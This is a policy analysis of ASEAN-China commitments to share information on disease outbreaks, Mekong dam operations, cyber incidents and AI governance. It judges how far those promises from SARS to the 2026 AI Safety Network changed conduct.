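The AI article in the 3.0 upgrade does not oblige any government to warn its neighbours about an accident, but China has promised Southeast Asia warnings about other dangers, mainly infectious disease and changes in the level of the Mekong River. Such promises are hard to judge because the government that makes one usually learns of the danger first, and its neighbours may never find out what it withheld.

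### How China hid SARS

SARS, an often fatal viral pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. Provincial officials treated it as a secret. China first reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, listing 305 cases and five deaths, and said it was under control. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, where he infected guests who carried the virus to Singapore, Vietnam and Canada. SARS killed 33 people in Singapore and five in Vietnam.

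China did not break a treaty by keeping quiet about SARS. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting disease, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever at the time.

In April, Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, made concealment harder by telling journalists that Beijing's hospitals held far more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised the city's case count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor.

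### The Bangkok meeting

Nine days later, China's new premier, Wen Jiabao, met ASEAN's leaders in Bangkok. Thailand's prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, had called an emergency ASEAN summit and invited him, according to Frontline's *ASEAN summit and China's case* (2003). Health ministers from the region had met in Kuala Lumpur on 26 April to prepare for the summit.

Wen was fairly frank. He told the leaders that the epidemic was not fully under control in China and was tending to spread to most provinces (Wen 2003, *Speech by Premier Wen Jiabao of China*). He said that China now reported its figures to the WHO every day and published them at home. Inter Press Service reported that he offered to let the WHO inspect any hospital it chose. He also told a press conference, "We have already learned our lesson." Vatikiotis (2003), in *Asean and China*, took this remark as a modest expression of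 regret.

The joint statement published by ASEAN (2003) instructed ministers to:

- link China's SARS information network with ASEAN's, using common rules and methods;
- name a contact point in every country, as part of a hotline network for emergencies;
- carry out joint research and training, and hold a symposium in China;
- screen travellers at departure and arrival.

China also pledged 10 million yuan, then worth about 1.2 million dollars, for joint programmes. The statement was not binding and did not specify which facts a government had to report or how soon.

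The follow-up was quick. China hosted the symposium in early June, and health ministers met in Siem Reap on 10 and 11 June to review what their governments had done. Their statement was headed "ASEAN is a SARS free region" (ASEAN, 2003). The WHO declared the worldwide outbreak contained on 5 July.

The Bangkok promises deserve little credit for that. Vietnam had stopped its outbreak the day before the leaders met, mainly by isolating patients. China had started reporting daily before Wen flew to Bangkok, so in the statement it mostly promised to continue. The statement therefore had little depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, during the outbreak itself. The implied promise to speak up early next time was more demanding.

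### Whether the habit lasted until COVID-19

After SARS, China built an online network that let hospitals report infections directly to the national authorities. It also accepted the revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. The new system seemed to work in 2013, when China reported the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu on 31 March and published the virus's genetic sequences the same day.

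COVID-19 was a harder test because the virus spread easily between people. Doctors in Wuhan recognised a SARS-like illness in late December 2019, and police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. The outside world learned of the outbreak on 30 and 31 December from leaked hospital notices and a public announcement by the city. The contact points promised in Bangkok do not appear to have carried the first warning.

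Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January but did not publish the result. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released it on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. China did not publicly confirm that people were infecting one another until 20 January.

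China was still faster than it had been with SARS. It reported COVID-19 in less than one month and admitted its extent in about seven weeks, compared with about three months and five months for SARS. But COVID-19 spread so fast that the shorter delay did more harm. Foreign ministers from ASEAN and China met in Vientiane on 20 February and again promised to share information promptly.

China's later behaviour was no better. After it lifted most of its restrictions in December 2022, it reported only a few dozen COVID-19 deaths in the first weeks of a huge wave. The WHO complained, and on 14 January 2023 China reported nearly 60,000 hospital deaths since 8 December.

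The reporting network had survived, but officials could still decide not to use it. Local leaders feared blame, and national leaders feared panic. The regional arrangements did little to offset either fear. In their plan for 2026 to 2030, ASEAN and China agree to carry out a memorandum on health cooperation "once adopted and signed".

### China's dams and its two gauges

The Mekong rises on the Tibetan plateau and flows through China, where it is called the Lancang, before reaching Myanmar, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. Farmers and fishermen downstream depend on its annual flood, which spreads silt over fields and fills the Tonle Sap, a Cambodian lake with one of the world's largest inland fisheries.

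Between 1993 and 2018 a Chinese state company, Huaneng, began operating eleven dams on the main river. The two largest reservoirs, Xiaowan and Nuozhadu, hold almost nine-tenths of the total storage, based on the figures for each reservoir in *Monitoring the Quantity of Water Flowing Through the Upper Mekong Basin* (Basist and Williams, 2020). Their operators hold water back in the wet season and release it in the dry season to even out electricity production over the year. Downstream, this makes the wet-season flood smaller and the dry-season river too high. Sudden changes in the water level can sweep away boats and riverside crops.

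Thailand, Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam manage the river together through the Mekong River Commission, set up under a binding 1995 agreement. China never joined, and it voted against the 1997 United Nations convention on shared rivers, which requires states to exchange data and warn one another of emergencies.

In 2002 China agreed to give the Mekong River Commission flood-season data. It sent rainfall and water-level data for June to October from two stations in Yunnan, one on the main river and one on a tributary, according to PreventionWeb's *China to provide the Mekong River Commission with year-round water data*. In emergencies it occasionally supplied dry-season figures too. The scholar Stuart Biba saw these emergency releases as an improvised way to calm criticism, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Beyond Water Data Sharing, Mekong-Lancang River Needs Accountable Water Governance*.

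None of this told the countries downstream how much water the dams were holding, which became the central question in 2019.

### The argument over the 2019 drought

In 2019 the lower Mekong fell to some of its lowest levels on record. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that lack of rain was the main cause, that China had suffered too, and that it had released extra water to help, according to *New Evidence How China Turned Off the Mekong Tap*.

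Alan Basist and Claude Williams tested this from space in a study by the research company Eyes on Earth, which the US State Department paid for. Wet ground gives off less microwave energy than dry ground, and satellites can measure the difference through cloud. Basist and Williams turned these measurements into an index of how much of the surface of the upper basin was liquid water, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared it with the height of the river at Chiang Saen, the first gauge in Thailand, for the 60 months from 1997 to 2001, before the largest dams existed. The best fit was:

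River height in metres = 0.921 + 0.554 × W + 0.954 × W²

W is the wetness index, averaged over the current month and the two before it because rain and melting snow take weeks to reach the gauge. If W is 2, the formula predicts a river height of about 5.8 metres. If the gauge shows only 4 metres, the river is about 1.8 metres lower than predicted, most likely because of the dams.

The formula explained 89 percent of the variation in the river's height in those years. It no longer fit after 2012, when the Nuozhadu dam began operating. For 2019, Basist and Williams found that the upper basin should have sent more water than usual downstream, but that the dams severely restricted the flow during the wet season.

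They also calculated that 126.44 metres of river height was missing over the 28 years, a figure that is easy to misread. It is the sum of the differences over the whole record and averages about 38 centimetres a month, which is less than the formula's typical error of 67 centimetres for a single month. The yearly pattern is better evidence, because the river was regularly too low in the wet season and too high in the dry season, as expected if the dams were storing water.

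China's foreign ministry called the explanation unreasonable and said that Yunnan had also had a serious drought. Chinese researchers argued that reservoirs relieve droughts by saving water for the dry months. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, acknowledged that the Commission later found strong evidence that poor rainfall was the core reason for the low flows of 2019 to 2021. But rain had been above normal in the upper basin, according to Cambodianess' *More Transparency and Cooperation Needed for the Mekong River to Survive*, and the dams kept nearly all of that water. So the dams made the drought worse on the main river, though they did not cause it.

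Wang's claim that China had released extra water is harder to assess. One participant in the Stimson Center's *Discussing China's Dams on the Mekong* suggested that some officials in Beijing may have wanted to help but lost out to Huaneng and the power grid company. He also acknowledged that the two big reservoirs may have been too low to release any water. Reservoir records would have settled the question, but China had not shared them.

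In August 2020, four months after the study came out, Premier Li Keqiang promised year-round data, and the two stations began sending it about ten weeks later, at the start of November, according to Global Times' *China begins sharing year-around data from the Lancang River* (2020). China faced other pressure that year, but the timing suggests that exposure helped change its position.

### Measuring reservoirs from orbit

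The Stimson Center and Eyes on Earth launched the Mekong Dam Monitor in December 2020, also with American support. It tracks the basin's 60 largest dams, in China and further south, and publishes results every week.

The Monitor combines the wetness model with a second method, called virtual gauges. Radar satellites can outline a reservoir's surface at night and through cloud. Analysts match the outline to a map of the valley's elevation to work out the water level and then the volume of water. If the level of a reservoir covering 200 square kilometres dropped by five metres, it would have lost about a billion cubic metres of water. Users can look at the images, and the team shares its code.

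Errors in elevation maps limit the accuracy of the Monitor's estimates, and the team estimates that the Monitor misses 15 to 20 percent of the basin's storage because it leaves out smaller reservoirs. The Stimson Center's *Consultative processes lead to more accurate monitoring of the Mekong* also acknowledges that the team needed to explain the limits of its wetness data better after the 2020 study. In 2022 the Commission used the Monitor's data in its report on the low flows. This is a stronger endorsement than praise from American officials, because two of the Commission's four members, Cambodia and Laos, are close to China.

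The Monitor proved useful within three weeks of its launch. The river below Jinghong, the Chinese dam nearest the border, began to fall at the end of December 2020. China did not notify the Commission until 5 January, when it said it was cutting the dam's outflow for work on the power grid. By then the Monitor's team had spotted the change and issued its first warning.

The Mekong Dam Monitor now warns people along the Thai-Lao border when it expects the river to rise or fall by more than half a metre, usually two to five days ahead. The Stimson Center's *Mekong Dam Monitor 2024 Progress Report* (2024) counts 38 warnings in 2022, 16 in 2023 and eight in 2024 up to early October. The team thinks China has started to run its dams more smoothly. That is plausible, but three years of figures are not enough to distinguish a change of policy from changes in rainfall and electricity demand. In 2025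 MacMurray still reported that sudden releases were causing floods in northern Thailand without warning.

The Monitor's 2026 data show why dam releases matter even in a wet year. Chinese dams released 12.5 billion cubic metres of water between December and May, the most in five years, according to the Stimson Center (2026). In one week in June, Nuozhadu alone released 2.3 billion cubic metres, nearly a fifth of its usable storage, and the Monitor's team published the figure within days.

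### What China has agreed to share

| Year | China's promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Rainfall and river levels from two stations in the flood season | China sent them each year |
| 2020 | The same data all year round | Began within about ten weeks |
| 2023 | Data on how it operates its dams, by the end of the year | Not delivered by October 2024 |
| 2026 | Real-time data from two stations | Signed on 19 November |

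China also now updates its routine hourly readings every 12 hours instead of once a day, which gives villages downstream more time to move boats and livestock. The Stimson Center believes that its monitoring hastened this change. Its staff have an interest in thinking so, but nobody else had been publishing evidence of the gaps so regularly.

China's 2023 promise, made at a joint meeting with the Commission, was the first to cover the dams themselves. Anoulak Kittikhoun, who then headed the Commission's secretariat, told Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, that the information "has not been shared yet" and that governments had long regarded dam operation as "very sovereign and independent". That October, a joint study by the Commission and China's own Mekong water centre called for sharing data on water storage and hydropower operations, according to The Star's *Nations should share data on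 Mekong* (2023). The Stimson Center's *Engineering the Mekong* (2026) still used satellite estimates in place of the missing data.

The newest agreement includes more countries but does not deepen cooperation much. Six countries signed a memorandum in Hanoi on sharing real-time data from 24 stations, according to *Mekong* (2026) in Báo Chính phủ, the Vietnamese government's newspaper. Cambodia will supply data from seven stations, Laos and Thailand six each, Vietnam two and Myanmar one. China will supply data from two, the same number as in 2002, although it controls the largest reservoirs. The article mentions river stations but no reservoirs.

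### When silence stops paying

China reported SARS fully only after patients had reached its neighbours and a surgeon had contradicted the official count. Shared figures on the Mekong are also hard to falsify, because the water reaches a Thai gauge a few days later. Exposure pushes Southeast Asian governments to disclose too. Laos began building the Sekong A dam in December 2020 without notifying the Commission, although the binding 1995 agreement required it to. The Monitor's team found the site on satellite images in late 2021 and published the discovery, and Laos gave notice in August 2022.

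Concealment must also have consequences if it is discovered. In April 2003 travellers were cancelling trips and the WHO was advising against visits to Beijing, so publishing credible figures had become the quickest way to reopen business. Officials in Wuhan had the opposite incentive in the first weeks of COVID-19, when a warning would have brought them immediate trouble and silence might still have turned out to be harmless. An official who learned of a cyber intrusion or an AI incident that no outsider had noticed would also be tempted to stay silent.

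Sharing information is easiest when nobody has to decide each time whether the news is bad. A river gauge sends its readings in dry weather and in floods, and a single reading reveals little about China's wider interests. Floods can also give China a reason to cooperate. During Typhoon Yagi in 2024, China exchanged information with Thailand and held back water to protect villages downstream, according to *Shared Water of Lancang-Mekong River, Jointly Compose a New Chapter of Cooperation* (2026), a commentary favourable to Beijing carried by the Lao state news agency KPL.

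Plans for releasing water, by contrast, would show how Huaneng runs its power stations and give Thai farmers evidence of who had flooded their fields. Publishing plans in advance also lets neighbours see when a government departs from them. According to Siow's *Mekong River group says water levels have decreased*, China promised during one rainy season not to restrict the flow from Jinghong until the end of the month, and the Commission then reported that the dam appeared to have begun restricting it early.

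## Cyber norms and contact points

Promises about hacking are the closest technical precedent for promises about AI. Both concern software, which has civilian and military uses and is hard for outsiders to observe, unlike a reservoir, which satellites can photograph. In both fields, private companies own most of the systems and hold much of the evidence. ASEAN's members and China have accepted the same list of rules for conduct online. Since 2015, security companies and governments have repeatedly accused hackers linked to China of breaking into Southeast Asian governments' computer systems.

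### Eleven norms and no ban on spying

In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including China, Malaysia, Russia and the United States, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary, non-binding norms for how states should behave online. In December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Three of the eleven restrict what a state may do or allow:

- It should not hack another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power or telephone network, in ways that break international law and cause intentional damage or disruption.
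- It should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts online.
- It should not attack another country's computer emergency response teams, the technicians who deal with serious incidents, or use its own team to attack others.

Under the other eight norms, states should protect their own infrastructure, help any state under attack that asks for help, and cooperate against criminals and terrorists. They should also secure the supply chains of technology products, report software flaws responsibly, respect human rights online, and work together on stability. They should weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident.

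None of the eleven norms forbids espionage. Chinese officers who copied a Philippine ministry's email without damaging anything would not clearly break any of them, nor would foreign spies who did the same in Beijing's networks. The governments that negotiated the norms had little wish to restrict their own intelligence services.

### ASEAN's subscription and its checklist

ASEAN's leaders asked in April 2018 for a concrete list of cyber norms that their governments could adopt. On 19 September their ministers agreed in Singapore to subscribe "in-principle" to all eleven UN cyber norms, making ASEAN the first regional organisation to do so (ASEAN, 2018). This took only five months because the ministers adopted a text that had been negotiated elsewhere and required little of them.

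Putting the norms into practice took longer. In its cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030, ASEAN (2026) records that members adopted an action plan in November 2021 and finished a checklist of practical steps in September 2024, nine years after the UN experts agreed on the norms. Some basic steps remain. For example, the norm that protects emergency teams works only if other governments know which teams to leave alone, so ASEAN suggests that each state publish a list of its teams.

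The strategy also lists, as "potential initiatives", a template for reporting incidents to other states, a study of what counts as a harmful practice, and periodic reviews of how well members follow the checklist. So eight years after the ministers subscribed to the norms, ASEAN had no regular way to check whether its members followed them. It still counted its work on norms under the previous strategy as complete, because members had produced the planned document. It counted 17 of that strategy's 19 initiatives as complete by the same method.

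### The Regional Forum's directory

China has taken part in the ASEAN Regional Forum's cyber work from early on. The forum's cyber work plan lists a workshop that China and Malaysia proposed to hold in Beijing in July 2015. According to the forum's records, in 2018 China led a proposal to share information on emergency responses to incidents and was looking for an ASEAN member to run it jointly.

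The ASEAN Regional Forum's main measure is a directory of contact points for real-time communication, which Malaysia and Australia had proposed by January 2018, according to the Forum. The directory is meant to reduce the risk that a misunderstanding during an incident leads to conflict. Joining is voluntary and creates no obligation, according to the Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report of the 2nd ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2019).

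If malicious software shut down a Vietnamese port and technicians traced its instructions to a computer in Guangdong, a Vietnamese official could look up the Chinese contact in the directory and ask for help. If criminals had hijacked the computer, the Chinese side could have it switched off, which would benefit both governments. If a Chinese agency had ordered the attack, the contact might not know, or might not be free to say. The directory therefore helps most when neither government is responsible.

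By April 2024 the directory covered 20 of the Forum's 27 participants, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chair's Summary Report* (2025). The report does not name the 20, so it is unclear whether China had joined. The organisers had tested whether the working-level contacts could be reached and found the directory in good order. They had not yet tested whether the senior officials could be reached, and those officials' authority would matter more in a crisis.

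A year later, Australia and Malaysia proposed an online simulation of the directory, and Singapore and the United States proposed a workshop on ASEAN's checklist, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report* (2025). Neither event is on the ASEAN Regional Forum's (2026) list of activities held in the year to July 2026, though participants did hold workshops on managing incidents and identifying critical infrastructure. Under the ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (2026), they should now update the directory and test the connections every year, and report the results to the Forum's cyber meeting.

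No public account describes a government using the directory during a real incident. This is weak evidence that none has, because officials might keep such a call confidential. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that the secretariats in charge of contact directories often lack data on whether members use them.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the body that agreed the Stockholm measures, reports that 98 percent of its states have named at least one person or office for its cyber contact directory. It also says members use the network to share information and help one another. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the OSCE, yet in the first hours of its 2022 invasion Russia disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used, according to the European Union, Britain and the United States.

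### A questionnaire that needed consensus

The ASEAN Regional Forum's consensus rule has made it difficult to ask how governments follow the norms. In April 2024 Australia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand proposed a workshop on an online survey in which each country would assess itself. According to the Forum, Russia objected that the proposal artificially broadened the UN norms. At the same meeting, participants hesitated over China's proposal for a seminar on online scams, partly because they wanted a clearer definition of a scam. China was willing to change the term, but by May 2025 the organisers had not announced a date.

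Definitions have been a problem throughout. Cambodia and Russia ran workshops on cyber terminology in 2022 and 2023, and participants noted that they had no common glossary. The Forum's new plan, which runs to 2036, still includes discussion of terminology. It also lists adopting "common, voluntary and non-binding norms" as work to be done, although the governments in the Forum had already accepted the UN's list.

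The official figures look much better. In 2025 the chairs of the ASEAN Regional Forum's cyber meeting judged that participants had carried out all ten cyber items in the Forum's previous plan, compared with 56 of 107 items across the whole plan. Cyber officials may have been more active than others, but the people who ran the meetings did the scoring. The Forum also admitted that many items were too ambiguous to assess and that organisers had not submitted final reports on many events.

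### Emergency teams and the defence centre

ASEAN has gone further among its own members. Its Regional Computer Emergency Response Team links the national teams so they can exchange warnings and coordinate during a crisis. The team's physical facility opened in Singapore in October 2024 (Abdul Aziz, 2024, *Newly Launched Asean Regional CERT Facility To Enhance Cybersecurity Collaboration*).

The team's information-sharing system was first tested in the annual ASEAN drill, the first that national teams attended in person at the new facility, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time*. Participants responded to a simulated cross-border incident. They also attended a workshop on "advanced persistent threats", skilled hackers who stay hidden in a network for long periods, often on behalf of a government (Bernama's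 *ASEAN, Partners Conduct Regional Drill To Bolster Defences Against Cyber Attacks*).

Chinese specialists joined the same series of drills in October 2023, alongside counterparts from Australia, India, Japan and South Korea, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, dialogue countries enhance cooperation in coping with cyberattacks* (2023). Technicians from rival states can practise together because the simulated attacker does not represent any of their countries.

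ASEAN's defence ministers have a separate centre in Singapore, the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence, which shares information and holds conferences. Philippine and Canadian officials met at its 2025 symposium to discuss bilateral cooperation, according to Market Monitor's *Phl, Canada boost cyber defense ties in Singapore meet* (2025). China deals with ASEAN's armed forces on cybersecurity through a working group of the wider defence meeting, to which governments make "voluntary, nonbinding" contributions (ADMM-Plus, 2025). No published account shows the regional team or the defence centre passing a warning between governments during a real attack, although the regional team is new and may pass warnings without announcing them.

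### Intrusions linked to China

In April 2015 the American security company FireEye described a group that had spied on governments in Southeast Asia and India for about ten years, and judged that China's government probably sponsored it. The group had registered web addresses that resembled ASEAN's and prepared attacks around ASEAN meetings. China's foreign ministry replied that China bans and punishes hacking.

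FireEye reported another case in July 2018, two months before ASEAN's ministers accepted the norms. It said a China-linked group had broken into Cambodia's election commission and several ministries ahead of a national election. Cambodia's close ties to Beijing evidently did not prevent the intrusion.

The most detailed public evidence came from American prosecutors, who in July 2021 published charges against four Chinese citizens over a hacking campaign whose targets included Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia. They identified three of the four as state security officers in Hainan. According to the indictment, hackers stole a Cambodian ministry's files in January 2018 about its discussions with China on the use of the Mekong. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a fabrication.

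Later reports concern the period after ASEAN had subscribed to the norms:

- **February 2022.** Hackers linked to China entered ASEAN's own mail servers and stole gigabytes of messages, according to a warning to governments that Wired magazine obtained and reported a year later.
- **August 2023.** The security company Palo Alto Networks found that a Chinese group had probably penetrated a Philippine government body for five days, in the same month as the water-cannon incident near Second Thomas Shoal.
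- **February 2024.** The Philippines said it had stopped attempts to break into government email and websites, and traced them to addresses in China.
- **July 2025.** Singapore announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure. The security company Mandiant links the group to China. In February 2026 Singapore disclosed that the targets included all four of its main telephone companies.

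The victims have been more cautious about blaming China than the security companies have. Philippine officials said they were accusing no state, and Singapore's minister named the group but no country. When a security company reported in 2021 that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of Indonesia's intelligence agency, the agency denied it. China objects even to cautious statements. Its embassy in Manila called the 2024 claims groundless and said that China lets nobody use its territory for hacking, which closely follows the norm on territory. Its embassy in Singapore protested against news reports connecting UNC3886 to China.

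Southeast Asian governments face similar accusations. FireEye reported in April 2020 that a group linked to Vietnam had been trying since January to hack China's emergency management ministry and the government of Wuhan, apparently to learn about COVID-19. Vietnam called the accusation baseless. If the report is right, Vietnam was trying to steal the kind of information that China had promised to share with its neighbours after SARS.

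### Why attribution rarely proves a breach

An investigator who finds an intruder in a Malaysian ministry's network might see stolen files going to a rented computer in Germany that takes orders from a hacked router in Thailand, where the trail may end. The investigator then compares the intruder's software, working hours and choice of targets with earlier cases. Any of these clues can mislead, because Chinese groups share tools and a careful attacker can imitate someone else's habits. Many consistent clues, or a mistake by the hackers, can still make a strong case. For example, in a 2018 investigation, FireEye found that hackers had left their computers open to the internet, with records of logins from Hainan.

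Strong technical evidence identifies a hacking group, but investigators still have to connect the group to a government. A contractor may steal files without orders and then sell them to a state agency. Spy agencies may have better evidence but refuse to publish it because that would reveal how they got it. Security companies publish more, but they earn money by finding dramatic threats, and many are American. UN experts wrote in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, so China can reject a charge and demand proof that the accuser cannot safely give.

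China has started making such accusations itself. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as American intelligence agents who had attacked the computers of the Asian Winter Games. Beijing therefore accepts that investigators can sometimes identify a state behind an attack, which weakens its general case against attribution. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Southeast Asian Perspectives on Cyber Security* (2025) found that people in the region know little about this change in Chinese practice.

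Even if it were certain who carried out an intrusion, that would often not establish a breach of the norms. The thefts from ASEAN's mail servers and the Cambodian ministry look like espionage, which the norms do not forbid. Singapore's telephone companies are critical infrastructure, but the government reported no disruption of service, and the norm covers damage and disruption, not entry. An intruder who hid software that could cut off the phones in a war might not break the norm until the software was used. An AI commitment would have a similar gap if it covered harmful uses of a system but let governments build and hide one.

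### Skills at home, little change abroad

The norms have probably helped ASEAN's governments protect themselves. A Japanese-supported training centre in Thailand had taught 2,741 officials by July 2025, and Singapore's centre had taught 2,033 senior officials, according to ASEAN. Malaysia and Brunei passed cybersecurity laws in 2024. Part of this would have happened anyway, since criminals gave every government a reason to act. Attackers demanded a ransom of 10 million dollars from Malaysia's airports, and ransomware crippled an Indonesian national data centre. But the checklist gave officials new to the subject a common set of tasks, and it gave outside donors something specific to fund.

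There is much less evidence that the norms restrained anyone. Reported intrusions continued after 2018, and none of the public accounts describes a government changing its plans because of the norms. China is not publicly known to have used hacking to shut down a Southeast Asian country's power or telephones, but it has little reason to do so in peacetime, so the norm against it may require very little change in China's behavior. ASEAN's regular cyber dialogues with China cannot settle individual cases, because ASEAN designed its dialogues with outside powers for exchanging views, not for advocating positions.

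The same governments have been more willing to accept binding rules about private criminals. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, commits states to help one another investigate such criminals. Even on this treaty, ASEAN and China have promised only to "explore the possibility" of working together to bring it into force.

China once made a narrow promise about its own hacking. In September 2015, while Washington was considering sanctions, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to benefit its companies. FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups fell from about sixty a month in 2013 to a handful in 2016. The agreement explains only part of this decline, which began in 2014, and by late 2018 American officials were saying that China had violated it. Still, the agreement had advantages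 that the eleven norms lack in Southeast Asia. It prohibited one specific kind of theft, the companies that lost secrets had a reason to look for it, and the United States could punish China if it continued. ASEAN's members have not asked China for a similar promise about spying on their ministries, and they have never threatened it with sanctions over hacking.

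## The AI agreements that ASEAN and China have made so far

ASEAN governments took nine years to turn the UN's cyber norms into a checklist, but they have moved faster on AI. Since February 2024 ASEAN has adopted two guides, a roadmap, a defence statement and a declaration on AI safety. It has also agreed on a five-year plan with China that includes AI, and at least seven of its members have signed up to an AI organisation that China founded. No published account of these texts mentions a duty to test a model, warn neighbours of an accident or limit what anyone builds. The AI article in the 3.0 upgrade of the ASEAN-China trade agreement is binding, but it requires only cooperation.

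### Advice for companies

ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, about a year after they agreed to write one. It is a voluntary handbook for organisations that develop or use AI commercially, and it does not cover military systems. ASEAN recommends that these organisations follow seven principles, including fairness, transparency and safety, and assess a system's risks before putting it into use. For example, a Thai bank that wanted software to decide on loans could conclude from the assessment that a wrong refusal would seriously harm a customer, and have an employee review every refusal. A bank that skipped the assessment would break no rule, and ASEAN would not know because companies do not report to it.

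Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, led the drafting of the guide, according to its own account, *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*. IMDA also chairs the working group that advises ASEAN's senior digital officials on AI policy, safety and standards. The guide closely resembles a framework that Singapore had published for its own companies, which helps explain the quick drafting. Ministers took a similar shortcut in 2018, when they subscribed to cyber norms that others had negotiated.

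In 2025 ASEAN approved an expanded guide on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and a Responsible AI Roadmap. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao (2026) described both as practical tools for member states. The expanded guide comes closer to safety measures in the strict sense because it recommends incident reporting and independent testing of models. But these are suggestions for national policymakers. ASEAN has no office to receive incident reports, and no government has promised to send any.

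The guides probably help officials in countries with few AI specialists, much as the cyber checklist did. Their effect on conduct is hard to trace. Vietnam, for example, passed a general AI law in December 2025, but it had domestic reasons to regulate and might have done so without any regional guidance.

### What the defence ministers promised

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on military AI at a retreat in Penang on 26 February 2025. The text, published by ASEAN (2025), has thirteen introductory paragraphs and four commitments. The verbs that open the commitments are "promote", "promote", "develop" and "encourage". The ministers will:

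- promote the accountable and responsible use of AI in defence, in line with international law;
- promote cooperation that raises the technological capabilities of their armed forces, through training, joint research and transfers of technology on agreed terms;
- develop cooperation to build their shared knowledge, using existing bodies such as the ADMM's cybersecurity centre in Singapore;
- encourage the working groups of the ADMM-Plus to take up AI "where appropriate".

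Two of the four commitments are therefore mainly about acquiring more military AI. In the introduction, the ministers acknowledge the dangers of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, and recognise a need for safeguards relating to "human judgement and control over the use of force". They left that phrase out of the commitments.

The firmest statement in the commitments is that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines". This makes people answerable for decisions without clearly requiring them to make those decisions. A navy could arguably keep the promise while letting software choose an armed drone boat's targets, as long as it named a commander who was responsible for the result.

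The statement does not require governments to tell their neighbours which AI systems their forces use, give notice before sending an autonomous boat into disputed waters, or show how they tested one. A breach would be difficult to define, and outsiders would have no way to detect one. Even the non-binding Stockholm measures gave other states a calendar of planned military activities to compare with what the armies did.

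China is not a party to the statement, but it could join the discussion through the ADMM-Plus working groups. Those groups hold exercises and exchange expertise, so they could in principle discuss how uncrewed craft should behave when they encounter one another. The ministers encouraged the groups to consider AI but did not assign them that topic.

### A safety network that has yet to open

The ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, has the most promising name among these texts. ASEAN's leaders declared it at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, citing a shared interest in using AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). Under the declaration, the network is voluntary and non-binding and respects national sovereignty, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a review of the text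 for civil society groups. The network is supposed to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. It may work with companies, universities and ASEAN's Dialogue Partners, so China, Japan and the United States could take part.

The leaders asked ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and asked Malaysia to return with a formal proposal.

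In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as reported in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*. That month Kao said the network would begin work in 2026. In May he said it would start "later this year", and on 18 July he told a meeting in Shanghai that ASEAN would formally establish it "within this year". No launch was reported at the November summit in Manila, and the network does not appear to be working as of early December.

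A year's delay is short by the standards of ASEAN security diplomacy, and the network could still open in the last weeks of 2026. The missing details matter more than the date. An office with a few staff could list each member's contact person for AI incidents and agree on a common way to test chatbots in Malay or Khmer, but without money it would only hold workshops. Either way, it would depend on what governments chose to tell it, as the Regional Forum's cyber directory does.

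Kao has offered the network to more than one partner. In January, according to ASEAN, he proposed that ASEAN and Japan use it to work on "safe and reliable use of AI". In May, at the opening of an AI centre in Beijing, he said it would help with "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision so that a regulator can see how they behave before the public uses them. Sandboxes would be the nearest thing to joint testing that ASEAN has proposed to China, but the plan depends on a body that does not yet exist.

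### What ASEAN and China have promised each other

ASEAN and China put AI in the economic chapter of their plan of action for 2026 to 2030. Two of the eight points under "Digital and Artificial Intelligence Cooperation" concern AI directly. In one, the two sides agree to promote exchanges and dialogue on AI governance and "explore potential collaboration", and in the other, to conduct research and training to improve AI's "application, innovation and security".

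Where AI appears in the plan matters because different ministries handle each chapter. The defence part, which covers dialogue among ministers, joint exercises and mine clearance, does not mention AI. The plan treats drones as a commercial matter, listing uncrewed aircraft beside electric vehicles as a sector for cooperation and proposing training in their civil use. Nothing in it covers how a Chinese drone and a Vietnamese patrol ship should behave when they meet. A government that wanted to raise this could cite the plan's general promise of confidence-building in emerging fields of security.

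In December 2025 ASEAN and China announced an initiative on digital governance. China promised closer communication and coordination with ASEAN on "AI security governance", with the aim of aligning policies, regulations and industry standards, according to MLex's *China, ASEAN forge new frontiers in AI security, cross-border data governance* (2025). The most concrete item, which concerns data transfers rather than AI, is a planned guide comparing ASEAN's and China's model contracts for sending personal data abroad, so that a company can more easily satisfy both. The two sides also plan to share more information about cyber threats.

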